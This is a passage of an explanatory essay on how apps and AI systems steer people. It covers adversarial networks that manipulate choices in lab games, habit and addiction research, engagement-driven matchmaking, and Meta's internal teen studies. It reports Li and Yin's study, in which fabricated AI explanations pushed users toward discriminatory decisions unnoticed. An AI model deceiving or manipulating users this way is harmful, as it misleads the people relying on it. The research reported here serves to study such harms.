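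The constraint is less fair than it looks, because it counts the rewards that the adversary assigns, and participants see only those on the square they choose. If the adversary places a reward on the other square while someone is choosing the target, it counts towards the quota but the person never learns of it. In an extreme case, someone might choose the target 70 times and the other square 30 times, with all 50 rewards falling on trials when the person chose the target. That person would see the target give a reward 25 times out of 70 and the other square never give one, although both squares were assigned 25 rewards each.

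To come close to this, the adversary has to predict what the person will do next. During the experiment, the stand-in tracked the participant's choices and rewards without making any choices of its own. The adversary used the stand-in's internal state to decide where to place the next rewards.

In simulated games, the adversary began by rewarding the target continuously. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square. It rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep the player choosing it and saved rewards for later. If the player strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated player tended to return to the target immediately after trying the other square without reward, so the adversary assigned a reward to the other square at that point.

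The researchers then tested the trained adversary on 157 new people, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. On average they chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. Tests with simulated players help to explain why it worked:

| Adversary trained on | Tested on | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for people | Stand-in for people | 76.4% |
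| Stand-in for people | 157 real people | 70% |
| Reward-learning model | Reward-learning model | 73.4% |
| Stand-in for people | Reward-learning model | 55.2% |
| Reward-learning model | Stand-in for people | 58.1% |

An adversary trained on either the textbook model of reward learning or the network standing in for people had only a small effect on the other. Most of the effect on the network therefore depended on details of human learning that it had picked up from data and that the textbook model lacks. The drop from 76.4% to 70% with real people is modest, and Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed.

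### Mistakes and trust

The second experiment measured self-control. Participants pressed the space bar whenever a common symbol appeared, such as an orange circle, and had to hold back when a rare one appeared, such as a blue triangle. The rare symbol appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about how each participant was responding.

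The researchers trained the stand-in on 770 people who saw the symbols in random order, and tested the adversary on 139 others. They excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors. People averaged 11.7 errors with the adversary's ordering and 9.5 with a random one. The adversary placed more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. It did not put them all there, probably because a cluster would have made people alert again. An extra 2.2 errors is a small effect, but the adversary used only a general pattern of declining attention and did not track anyone.

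In the third experiment, the adversary played a trust game with a person for ten rounds. In each round, the person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it. The experimenters tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which returned none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tripled amount. The researchers trained the stand-in on data from 232 people who had played against random repayments.

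They then trained two adversaries with different objectives. The first maximised its own earnings over the game. It repaid generously at the start, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little in an early round, it repaid up to 75% to encourage them. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a strategy of random repayment did.

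The second adversary played against 155 people, and its objective was to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. If someone invests 10 units, for example, the adversary receives 30, and returning 10 leaves each player with 20. If the person invests less than 5, no repayment can make the round equal, because the person has kept more than the adversary receives. This adversary also repaid generously early on to build trust, but then kept its repayments in proportion to the investments. The gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayment or with the selfish adversary. The same method and model of people produced either exploitation or fairness, depending on the objective.

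### Who is easiest to steer?

The 70% figure is an average, and some participants were much easier to steer than others. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the two-square and space-bar tasks using networks with only four internal units, small enough to inspect. The researchers looked for fixed points, the states a network settles into if the same event keeps happening, such as choosing a particular square and getting nothing.

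The fixed point for that event was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 with the adversary. If these are log-odds of choosing the same square again, the probability rises from about 44% to 75%. Repeated disappointment leaves people slightly inclined to switch in ordinary play, but with the adversary they tend to stay with a square that repeatedly goes unrewarded. On this account, the adversary wins individual trials and also changes how people respond to losing.

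George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point in ordinary play predicted how susceptible they would be to the adversary, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36% of people resisted the adversary, and they had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. If the result holds up, a company could work out who is easy to steer before trying to steer anyone. It could also use the measurement to protect those people, and the researchers propose using it to audit reward schedules.

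The correlation may be partly a statistical artifact. If susceptibility means a change from a person's own starting point, some negative correlation will appear even without a real link, because extreme starting values are partly noise and later measurements tend to be closer to the average. Predicting the susceptibility of new people in a different task would be a stronger test.

### Altered explanations

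Choosing between two squares on a screen is very different from most decisions. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin used a setting more like a workplace. Participants judged cases with the help of an AI system that gave a recommendation and an explanation. The explanation listed scores for how much each feature of the case, such as age or education, had counted for or against the recommendation.

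There were four tasks: guessing whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and judging whether a text was politically biased or toxic. For each task, Li and Yin trained a small network on the decisions of between 42 and 80 people. It predicted whether a person would say yes or no, given the case, the recommendation and the explanation, and was right between 65% and 79% of the time. They then searched for new explanations with this rule:

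choose e′ to minimise L(H(x, m, e′), ŷ), subject to sign(Σ e′ᵢ) = sign(m)

x is the case, m is the AI's recommendation (+1 or −1), and e′ is the new list of scores. H is the network's prediction of the person's decision, ŷ is the decision the manipulator wants, and L measures the mismatch between the two. The constraint makes the scores add up in favour of the original recommendation, so the explanation does not openly contradict it. Participants saw the same recommendations as everyone else, and only the reasons differed. These reasons were fabricated, since the procedure started from random scores and never consulted the AI system.

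In the hostile version, the explanations pushed participants toward discriminatory judgments, such as that men earned more than $50,000 and women less, or that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Li and Yin compared these participants' decisions with those of people who saw explanations from two standard methods. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in wrong "yes" answers and, separately, in wrong "no" answers.

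The altered explanations significantly widened the first gap in the income and reoffending tasks, and the second gap in the political-bias task. Their effect on toxicity judgements was only marginally significant. Only three of the eight comparisons showed clear effects, so the paper's conclusion that people are "easily influenced" is somewhat strong. But the manipulation needed data from fewer than a hundred people per task, and it affected decisions where discrimination matters.

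Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally did not notice anything wrong. The evidence is indirect, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and could not compare the two. Still, it suggests that people who use a manipulated explanation in the normal way may not find it suspicious.

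Li and Yin also used the method to help people. They set the target to the answer most likely to be correct according to combined human and AI judgement, and accuracy improved in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, toxicity, people were already right more than 80% of the time. The explanations in this version were fabricated too, and participants again rated them no differently. Even the helpful version may therefore count as process harm.

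### From short games to real products

Steering people was easier in the games than it would be in a real product. Participants had no reason to prefer one square to the other, so a small push could decide their choice. Well-timed football clips in a feed are unlikely to turn someone who dislikes football into a fan. The adversary also controlled every reward, whereas a social media platform controls which posts people see and when notifications arrive, but not what their friends write. Participants in a paid study also have a reason to stay until the end, while a dissatisfied user can close the app.

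The games also did not show whether the effect lasts, because they measured choices only while the adversary was still arranging the rewards. A person who chose the left square 70% of the time may have had no preference for it the next day. In that case, the adversary would have changed the person's choices during the game but not their preferences, much as when an app gets someone to watch one more clip. Even a temporary effect like this can do harm if it happens every night.

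In other ways, the games made steering harder. No rule requires a platform to reward people for leaving the app as often as for staying on it. The adversary had 100 trials with each person, while an app may record thousands of responses a week for years. The adversary could use only smiley faces, symbols or repayments, not pictures, friends, conversation or messages matched to a person's personality.

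The most important difference may be that companies can keep learning from live users. The stand-in had learned from people playing under ordinary conditions, so its predictions are less reliable when a good adversary pushes people into unusual situations. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that researchers could correct this by collecting data on how people respond to the adversary, retraining the stand-in, and repeating the process. They would need to recruit new participants each time, while a recommender system collects such data during normal use.

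## How do apps build habits, and how much use is compulsive?

An influence like that of Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary can last by becoming a habit, because people keep repeating a habitual action after its reward has shrunk or stopped. Habitual, heavy and compulsive use are different, although discussions of social media often mix them up. Someone who opens Instagram at every bus stop has a habit, even if it takes only five minutes a day. Someone who spends four hours a day on it to run a shop is a heavy user and may be content with that. Use is compulsive when a person wants to cut down but repeatedly fails, and the use causes harm such as lost sleep or neglected schoolwork.

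### Cue, action and reward

A habit starts with an action that brings a reward. Someone bored on a bus opens an app and finds a funny video. If this happens often enough, boredom on a bus becomes a cue, and the person opens the app without considering whether it will be worth it. They may then open it even when doing so conflicts with their plans.

Apps can influence each step. A notification supplies a cue when the user's surroundings don't. *Social Media Use in Youth*, an American Psychiatric Association resource document (Velez, Rached and colleagues, 2026), describes push notifications as alerts that prompt people to return to an app they are not using. A system that has learned which alerts bring a user back can time them accordingly.

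Infinite scroll loads new posts as the user moves down the page, so they never reach a "next page" button where they would have to decide whether to go on. Autoplay starts the next video by itself, so the user keeps watching unless they act to stop. The reward comes from the content, which the recommender system selects. Some items are much better than others, so there is always a chance that the next one will be worth waiting for.

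Notifications start sessions, while infinite scroll and autoplay mostly lengthen them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, these two features would raise p, the chance that a user continues whether or not, on reflection, they want to stop. A long session is therefore not by itself a sign of habit, since a person might rarely open an app but find it hard to close. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, writing in Your Local Epidemiologist's *What many parents are missing about the social media verdict and addiction* (2026), says children spend more time on platforms with infinite scroll and autoplay than they otherwise would, but she does not say how much more.

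### Likes and the timing of posts

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people to find out whether likes work as rewards in everyday life. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

The researchers treated each user as choosing how long to wait before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting delays the next batch of likes. In a simple version of this trade-off, τ is the gap between posts in days, C is how much the effort bothers the user, and R̄ is the average reward per day. The cost of a gap is then

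C/τ + R̄τ

which is smallest when τ = √(C/R̄). With C = 9 and R̄ = 1, the best gap is three days. If the reward rate rises to 2.25, the best gap falls to two days. Users do not need to calculate any of this. In the full model they learn from experience, adjusting the gap after each post according to how the likes compared with what they expected.

For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which likes made no difference. When a user's reward rate was high for that user, the next post came about 18%, or roughly eight hours, sooner. The differences on the three forums were 8%, 16% and 18%.

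These figures could partly reflect other causes. Someone on holiday, for example, may post more often and also get more likes because their pictures are better. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The likes appeared to come from other participants, but the researchers controlled them, giving each post between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes, so likes do affect how often people post, but the effect is modest.

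When people stop getting likes, those who post out of habit carry on, while those who are learning from rewards slow down. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* compared seven explanations for the posting times of 2,696 Twitter users. A combination of reward learning and habit fitted the data best, and it also fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Frequent posting was only weakly correlated with habit (about 0.1), and the study found no relationship between habit and wellbeing.

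Both studies are about posting, but most people spend far more of their time on social media looking at other people's posts than posting. The studies also provide little evidence about compulsive use. Lindström and colleagues point out that their data do not show whether intense use is addictive.

### Paying people to cut down

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how much app use in one period carries over to the next and how much of it people would rather avoid. They define digital addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. This definition is much broader than a clinician's because it does not require serious harm.

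Their model represents habit as a stock that past use builds up:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is how much a person uses the apps in period t, sₜ is the habit stock at the start of that period, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much carries over to the next. Each additional unit of stock raises use in the same period by λ. Temptation is represented by γ. In the moment, people act as though each hour on the apps were worth γ dollars more than they had judged in advance.

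In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants initially used for an average of 153 minutes a day. The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, or $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. In a separate random draw, they gave 60% of participants a tool for setting their own daily limits. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people had to decide in advance.

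The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. The group offered the payment still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, although nobody paid participants to set them. In the final weeks, 78% of the people with the tool still had limits that would have restricted their earlier use. People who were content with their use would have had little reason to keep such limits.

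From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that ρ is about 0.3 and λ about 1.15. Suppose a new feature gets someone to spend an extra 60 minutes a day on an app for three weeks, and the company then removes it. The model predicts that the extra use would fade gradually:

| Three-week period | Extra habit stock at the start | Extra minutes of use per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.3 × (0 + 60) = 18 | 1.15 × 18 ≈ 21 |
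| 3 | 0.3 × (18 + 20.7) ≈ 11.6 | 1.15 × 11.6 ≈ 13 |
| 4 | 0.3 × (11.6 + 13.4) ≈ 7.5 | 1.15 × 7.5 ≈ 9 |

If the pattern continued, the increases after the first period would add up to about 58 minutes, almost as much as the feature added while it was there. The example assumes that habits grow the same way they fade, but the experiment only reduced use. It also extends the pattern beyond the two periods the researchers observed after the payments.

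The limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. Giving in to temptation today also strengthens the habit tomorrow, which in the model roughly doubles the effect in the long run. Allcott and colleagues therefore conclude that without self-control problems, people would use the apps for 48 minutes (31%) less a day.

About half of that reduction comes from the model. The effect of the limits should have grown as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly, which counts against the model. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. Roughly half of the time the limits saved also went to other apps on the phone. But the calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which probably makes the estimate too low. The participants were volunteers during the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, so the figure may not apply to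 other people or to ordinary times.

The 31% is a share of time, not people. Someone who watches two more videos than they meant to every night contributes to it without being a compulsive user. A policy brief by the same economists (Brookings, 2026) presents the experiment as evidence on whether people are addicted and rounds the figure to about a third, which a reader could easily take to mean that a third of users are addicted. The estimated effect of temptation varied widely, from under 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants to over 100 minutes for 13%.

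Participants knew about their habits but barely acted on that knowledge. They correctly predicted that the payment for cutting down would go on affecting them after it ended. They also learned of the payment three weeks before it began, so they could have made it easier to earn by cutting down early. Their early reduction was only about 12% of what the model predicts for someone who takes habit fully into account.

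The experiment does not show why the effect lasted. Cues may have weakened, but people may also have lost touch with online friends or lost track of what they had been following. It also does not separate the effect of ranking from that of everything else in the apps, so it is unclear how much of the habit a recommender system creates.

### Predicting when someone will quit

A company that wants to keep people coming back can try to predict when they are about to stop. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, proposed doing this in competitive online games. These games usually match players of similar skill, on the assumption that fair contests are the most enjoyable. The researchers, several of whom worked for the games company Electronic Arts, suggested instead choosing opponents so that as few players as possible would quit.

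They found that the risk of quitting depended on a player's last three results in one of the company's games. After three losses in a row, 5.1% of players stopped playing for at least a week, compared with about 2.7% after two losses and then a win. The share was 3.7% after three wins, and 4.9% after two wins and then a loss.

Suppose Ana has just lost twice and Ben has just won twice. If Ana wins their match, her risk of quitting is 2.7% and Ben's is 4.9%, a total of 7.6%. If Ben wins, Ana's risk is 5.1% and Ben's is 3.7%, a total of 8.8%. The system would therefore keep more players on average if Ana won. It can't decide the result, but it can make her more likely to win by matching her with a less skilled opponent who is on a winning streak. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did something similar when it briefly increased the rewards for players who strayed from the target.

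The full system calculates this for every possible pair of waiting players, using the estimated probability of each result. It then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total risk. Chen and colleagues tested it in a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches, this time counting players as lost if they did not play again within eight hours. With 200 or more players waiting, the system kept about 0.7% more of them per round than matching by skill did. With 100 waiting, it kept slightly fewer. The researchers calculate that a 0.7% advantage would grow to 15% over 20 rounds.

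That estimate is optimistic because the simulated players quit according to the same model that the system used to match them, so its predictions could not be wrong in the way they would be with real people. The paper suggests that a company could replace the goal of keeping players with another, such as increasing playing time or spending. Under any of these goals, the system would treat a player who wanted one more match the same as a player who had been trying to stop for an hour. Players who assumed that the game matched them for a fair contest could not tell why they had met a particular opponent.

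Chen and colleagues do not report using the system on live players, and games companies disclose little about how they choose players' opponents. The Sky Betting case is better evidence that companies act on predictions about their users, although the models described there were used to identify valuable customers rather than those about to leave.

### How many people are addicted?

Estimates of how many people are addicted to social media range from about 2% to 24%, largely because researchers count different things. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction*, a paper on Chinese university students, repeats an estimate of about 24% of users. Velez and colleagues cite 17%, from a 2022 review that pooled surveys from around the world. They put "addiction" in quotation marks because neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5-TR and the ICD-11, recognises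 social media addiction as a disorder. Kuntz (2026), in *Engineered Addiction*, notes that the condition might fit an existing category for "other specified" addictive behaviours.

Some questionnaires count habits as symptoms. One of the addiction scales that Allcott and colleagues used asks whether people checked social media, text messages or email as soon as they woke up. Many people do this and don't want to stop. In the same study, 84% of participants often or always experienced at least one of the milder symptoms, such as using their phone for longer than they intended. The figure was 41% for the more severe symptoms, which include withdrawal and relapse. A survey that treated any one symptom as addiction would therefore count a very large share of the population as addicted.

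Stricter criteria give much lower figures. In *Hooked on virtual social life*, 18.1% of people were highly preoccupied with social media, but only 5% reached the threshold for problematic use on a common scale. The paper points out that people may think about social media because their friends are there, much as they might think about an in-person conversation. *Gaming and Social Media Addiction in University Students* found that 2.9% of students met its criteria for a disorder. Most students with a disorder showed signs of heavy involvement, but so did many without one, which made these signs poor predictors. Negative consequences were less common and predicted a disorder much better. This is a good reason not to infer compulsive use from hours of use.

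The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood asked 380 American Instagram users whether they thought they were addicted and what symptoms they had, according to a press release, Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025). Of these users, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted and 5% agreed substantially, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think news coverage may help to explain the gap. They found 4,383 American news articles from a three-year period that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit".

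They also tested the effect of the label "addiction" in an experiment with 824 other users. Those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and Instagram more. If people who feel less in control make less effort to change, the label could do harm. However, the press release reports only feelings and blame, not whether anyone later used Instagram more.

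The 2% figure represents about eight people, so it is imprecise. The participants were 44 years old on average. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María calls their age the study's most important limitation and recommends repeating the study with people aged 12 to 30. She adds that people with substance addictions may take a long time to realise they have a problem, or may never realise it. If the same is true of social media, asking people whether they are addicted will miss some of those who are.

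Esther Rincón, a psychologist who also responded to the study, agrees that habit and addiction are different. Someone who scrolls in bed every night has a habit, she says, and it is a problem only if missing a night makes the person restless or irritable. She also says that clinicians see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. Patients rarely come for help with Instagram alone, and usually have another condition, such as anxiety, depression or a substance addiction. That makes it hard to tell how much of their difficulty the app has caused.

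Clinical experience gives a different impression from surveys, partly because clinics see the people with the worst problems. Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist at Stanford, testified for the plaintiff in the trial that ended in March 2026 with a verdict against Meta and Google. According to California Insider's *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff’s Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial*, she said that about 40% of patients at Stanford's adolescent recovery clinic now present with social media addiction. This is strong evidence that some young people need treatment, but the clinic mostly treats alcohol and drug problems, so its patients are not typical of teenagers in general.

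Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, avoided the word "addiction" in his testimony at the same trial. According to Newsday (2026), he said the company used "problematic use" to mean "someone spending more time on Instagram than they feel good about", and that this "definitely happens". His definition is broader than compulsive use, since it includes people who regret an hour of scrolling but have never tried to cut down. The disagreement in court was therefore more about how serious such overuse is and who is responsible for it than about whether it happens.

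The stricter studies suggest that a few per cent of adult users use social media compulsively, while many more spend longer on it than they would like. Even 2% of the roughly 240 million Americans who use social media would be almost five million people. There is no comparably reliable figure for teenagers. Nesi, in Your Local Epidemiologist, would reserve the word "addiction" for the small number who cannot stop despite serious harm to their lives. She argues that this narrower definition strengthens the case for holding platforms responsible, because calling everyone addicted shifts attention from a product's design to the diagnosis of individual users.

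## How do platforms use social comparison and the fear of being left out?

Some people return to an app mainly because other people are on it. They want to know how they compare with their friends, and they worry about missing what their friends are talking about. *Keeping up with the e-Joneses* (2015) cites earlier research in which people reported comparing themselves with others about once a day. It argues that social networks offer many more opportunities for comparison, especially upward comparison with people who seem to be doing better.

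Users supply much of the material for social comparison themselves. They take several photographs and post the best one, so people scrolling compare their own ordinary days with other people's holidays. Like and follower counts turn popularity into a score. In Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman's *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, a 17-year-old described classmates who treated follower counts as if they were stamped on people's foreheads.

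Platforms can use ranking to show users the most enviable posts. Suppose a user's friends post 100 pictures in a day, ten of them enviable, and the user looks at 20. If the platform showed the pictures in the order they were posted, about two of those 20 would be enviable. If it ranks them by predicted likes instead, and the enviable pictures attract the most likes, the user may see all ten.

The ranking also adapts to each person. Lindsay Dubin, 19, told the Journal that after she searched Instagram for workouts, her Explore page filled with weight-loss advice and "ideal" bodies. An algorithm chooses the posts on that page. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that Instagram recommended pro-anorexia accounts to users who had shown an interest in getting thin.

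### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Some of the best evidence that comparison harms people comes from before ranked feeds existed. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges at different times before opening to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the dates it arrived at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health.

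Their method compares changes over time between colleges. Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 25% to 29% at a college that has just got Facebook, and from 25% to 27% at one still waiting for it. Facebook can't have caused the two-point rise at the second college, so the researchers would attribute only two of the four points at the first college to Facebook. The dates weren't assigned at random, so this works only if depression would have changed by the same amount at both colleges without Facebook. The researchers therefore also compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, which doesn't require that assumption.

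Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations on an index, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. On a standard depression scale, this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. The effect was strongest among students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk. In that group, diagnoses of depression and the use of antidepressants also rose.

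Braghieri and colleagues did not measure social comparison directly, but two patterns suggest that it caused the harm. The harm was larger for students who lived off campus, were poorer, or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, and who might therefore think their lives compared badly with their peers'. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which fits what people were posting at the time. The researchers found no sign that the harm came from changes in students' own drinking or drug use.

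Social exclusion could also explain the first pattern, because students who lived off campus were more likely to miss campus social events. A photograph of a party can hurt because everyone looks happy or because the viewer was not invited. Facebook had no news feed during most of this period, so the study shows that a platform can do harm just by making comparisons easy, but it cannot show how much ranking adds to that harm.

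### Meta's own research

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, studied teenagers on Instagram through focus groups, diaries and surveys. The Wall Street Journal obtained their slides. In the best-known result, 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made things worse at times when they were already unhappy with their bodies. A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." That slide summarised research on girls who already had body image issues, so it does not mean that Instagram harmed a third of all girls.

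The researchers thought social comparison was worse on Instagram than on its rivals. TikTok centred on performance, and Snapchat's jokey filters kept attention on the face, while Instagram focused on bodies and lifestyles. They found that 40% of teenage boys experienced negative comparison. They judged that the effects were manageable for most teenagers and possibly outweighed by the fun of using the app.

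These figures record what teenagers believed was affecting them, and those beliefs could be wrong. Two of the company's researchers told the Journal that the causes of some findings were unclear and that some samples were small. Mosseri, Instagram's head, said in May 2021 that the app's effect on teenagers' wellbeing was probably "quite small". After the Journal obtained the slides, he said that some of the problems were not necessarily widespread but that "their impact on people may be huge", which is consistent with his earlier statement.

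In March 2021, the researchers recommended showing less celebrity content about fashion, beauty and relationships, and more posts from close friends. An employee objected that teenagers came to Instagram to see the lives of the very photogenic top 0.1%. "People use Instagram because it's a competition," a former executive told the Journal. If the employee and the executive are right, a system that maximises engagement is likely to keep showing the posts that make people feel worse.

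Instagram tested hiding like counts in Project Daisy and saw no change in overall measures of wellbeing. This suggests that like counts affect wellbeing less than the pictures do, although an average could miss a benefit to the teenagers who worried most about likes. Instagram still gave users the option to hide the counts in May 2021, after executives argued that the press and parents would take it as a sign that the company cared. Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states also includes limits on like counts.

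Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters report from October 2025, describes a later internal study in which Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then sampled three months of the posts they saw on Instagram. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of posts were "eating disorder adjacent", for instance because they judged body types, compared with 3.3% for the others.

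Meta's researchers said they could not tell whether the posts made teenagers feel bad or teenagers who already felt bad sought them out. Both could happen at once, because when someone lingers over a picture of a thin body, a ranking system will predict more viewing time for the next one. Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive material in the study, because the company had built them to catch posts that broke its rules, and these posts did not. Language models may not easily close this gap. *Psychologically Potent, Computationally Invisible* (2026) reports that they can write posts that provoke comparison but fail to detect them. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that Meta had since July 2025 halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed teenagers.

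Unlike these two studies of teenagers, Meta's Project Mercury tested what happens when people stop using Facebook. According to a court filing by American school districts, unredacted in November 2025, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports the districts' claim that Meta then ended the project and told Congress it could not measure whether its products harmed teenage girls. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, other unredacted documents show Meta rebuffing staff who wanted to study effects on teenagers' health.

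Stone replied that Mercury had been a pilot to see whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects, and that it had failed (quoted in LegalReader's *Lawsuit*, 2025). He said the people whose mood improved were those who already thought Facebook was harming them. This objection is reasonable, since people who leave Facebook know they have left. It is a weaker explanation for why Meta didn't publish the result, which it could have released with that caveat. The filing's account gives no effect size, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement was large.

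### Making absence costly

Comparison makes some people feel worse while they are on a platform, but other features make them feel worse for leaving it. Snapchat's streaks, for example, count the consecutive days on which two friends have each sent the other a picture or video. If either misses a day, the count returns to zero. Someone who takes a week away from the app therefore ends the streak for both friends, perhaps after hundreds of days, so daily use becomes an obligation to the friend as well as a habit.

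Snapchat has also ranked friendships. Paying subscribers could see their place among a friend's closest contacts, drawn as a planet orbiting the friend. The position depended on how much the two communicated compared with the friend's other contacts, so a teenager who used the app less could see a friendship appear to weaken. They could also find out that their best friend was closer to several other people. Snap, which runs Snapchat, turned the feature off by default in 2024 after press reports that it was upsetting young users.

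A platform can also make things worse for people who never joined. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, point out that people without an account can't see comments on TikTok or full threads on X. Such restrictions can increase demand without improving the product, because people will also join if staying out becomes unpleasant enough.

### Paying for everyone to leave

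An ordinary measure of a product's value to people would miss this kind of pressure. If a student refuses $40 to give up TikTok for a month, an economist would normally conclude that the student gains more than $40 from it. But the student may only want to avoid being the one person without it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, all American college students.

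Each student responded to a series of offers to reveal the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. A computer would then draw an offer, and a student selected for the study would get that full amount if it was above their minimum. Students had no reason to exaggerate, because asking for more could only make them lose a deal they wanted.

The researchers then described a mass deactivation that would go ahead if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the student's university. They asked what payment the student would need to leave if everyone else taking part had received an offer too. Finally, they asked whether the student would have all the participants leave together, with the researchers compensating the others. Students could demand money for this or give up money to make it happen.

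| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | need $55 | need $47 |
| Leaving when other participants also have an offer | need $39 | need $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The amounts are averages. On the last question, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave.

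To see how someone can need $55 to leave and also be willing to pay $24 for the platform to go away, set the value of a world without TikTok at zero. Let u(on) be the value of using it while others do, and u(off) the value of staying off while others use it. Then:

payment needed to leave alone = u(on) − u(off) = 55

value of TikTok's existence = u(on) = −24

It follows that u(off) = −79. On these figures, the average user loses $24 from TikTok's existence but would lose $79 by being the only one without it, so they stay. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It occurs whenever u(off) < u(on) < 0, and even people with perfect self-control can be in one. Deleting the app alone makes a person worse off, so the only good way out is for many people to leave together.

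The students in the trap may be choosing sensibly between bad options, which is closer to coercion than to manipulation. Their situation is more like manipulation if the platform leads them to overestimate what they would miss. Bursztyn and colleagues allow for both possibilities. Among users who would prefer the platform not to exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. That answer could cover fear of being excluded or curiosity about the news.

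The amounts are less certain than the reasoning behind them. Only 57% of the TikTok users who began the survey and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Participants put the chance of a mass Instagram deactivation at about 45%, but those who thought it more likely wanted even more for everyone to leave. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with the 60% who would have paid for themselves and their classmates to take a month off it.

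The researchers also considered whether students might just dislike technology companies or seeing others on their phones. They ran the same experiment with map apps, which students wanted to keep even when everyone else would lose them too. This rules out a general dislike of apps, but not a dislike of social media in particular.

### Small average effects

People who leave these platforms feel slightly better on average, a smaller gain than might be expected if the platforms leave many users worse off. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) found that people who left Facebook for four weeks reported a modest improvement in wellbeing. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, which academics and Meta employees ran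 together before the 2020 US election.

The study included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. A randomly chosen 27% were offered $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest were offered $25 to stay off for one week. Because both groups left for a time, they all knew they were in a study about leaving. This reduces the expectation effects that Stone described but does not remove them.

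The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The average change across the individual questions was equivalent to 3.8% of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Instagram result did not meet the study's threshold for significance once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

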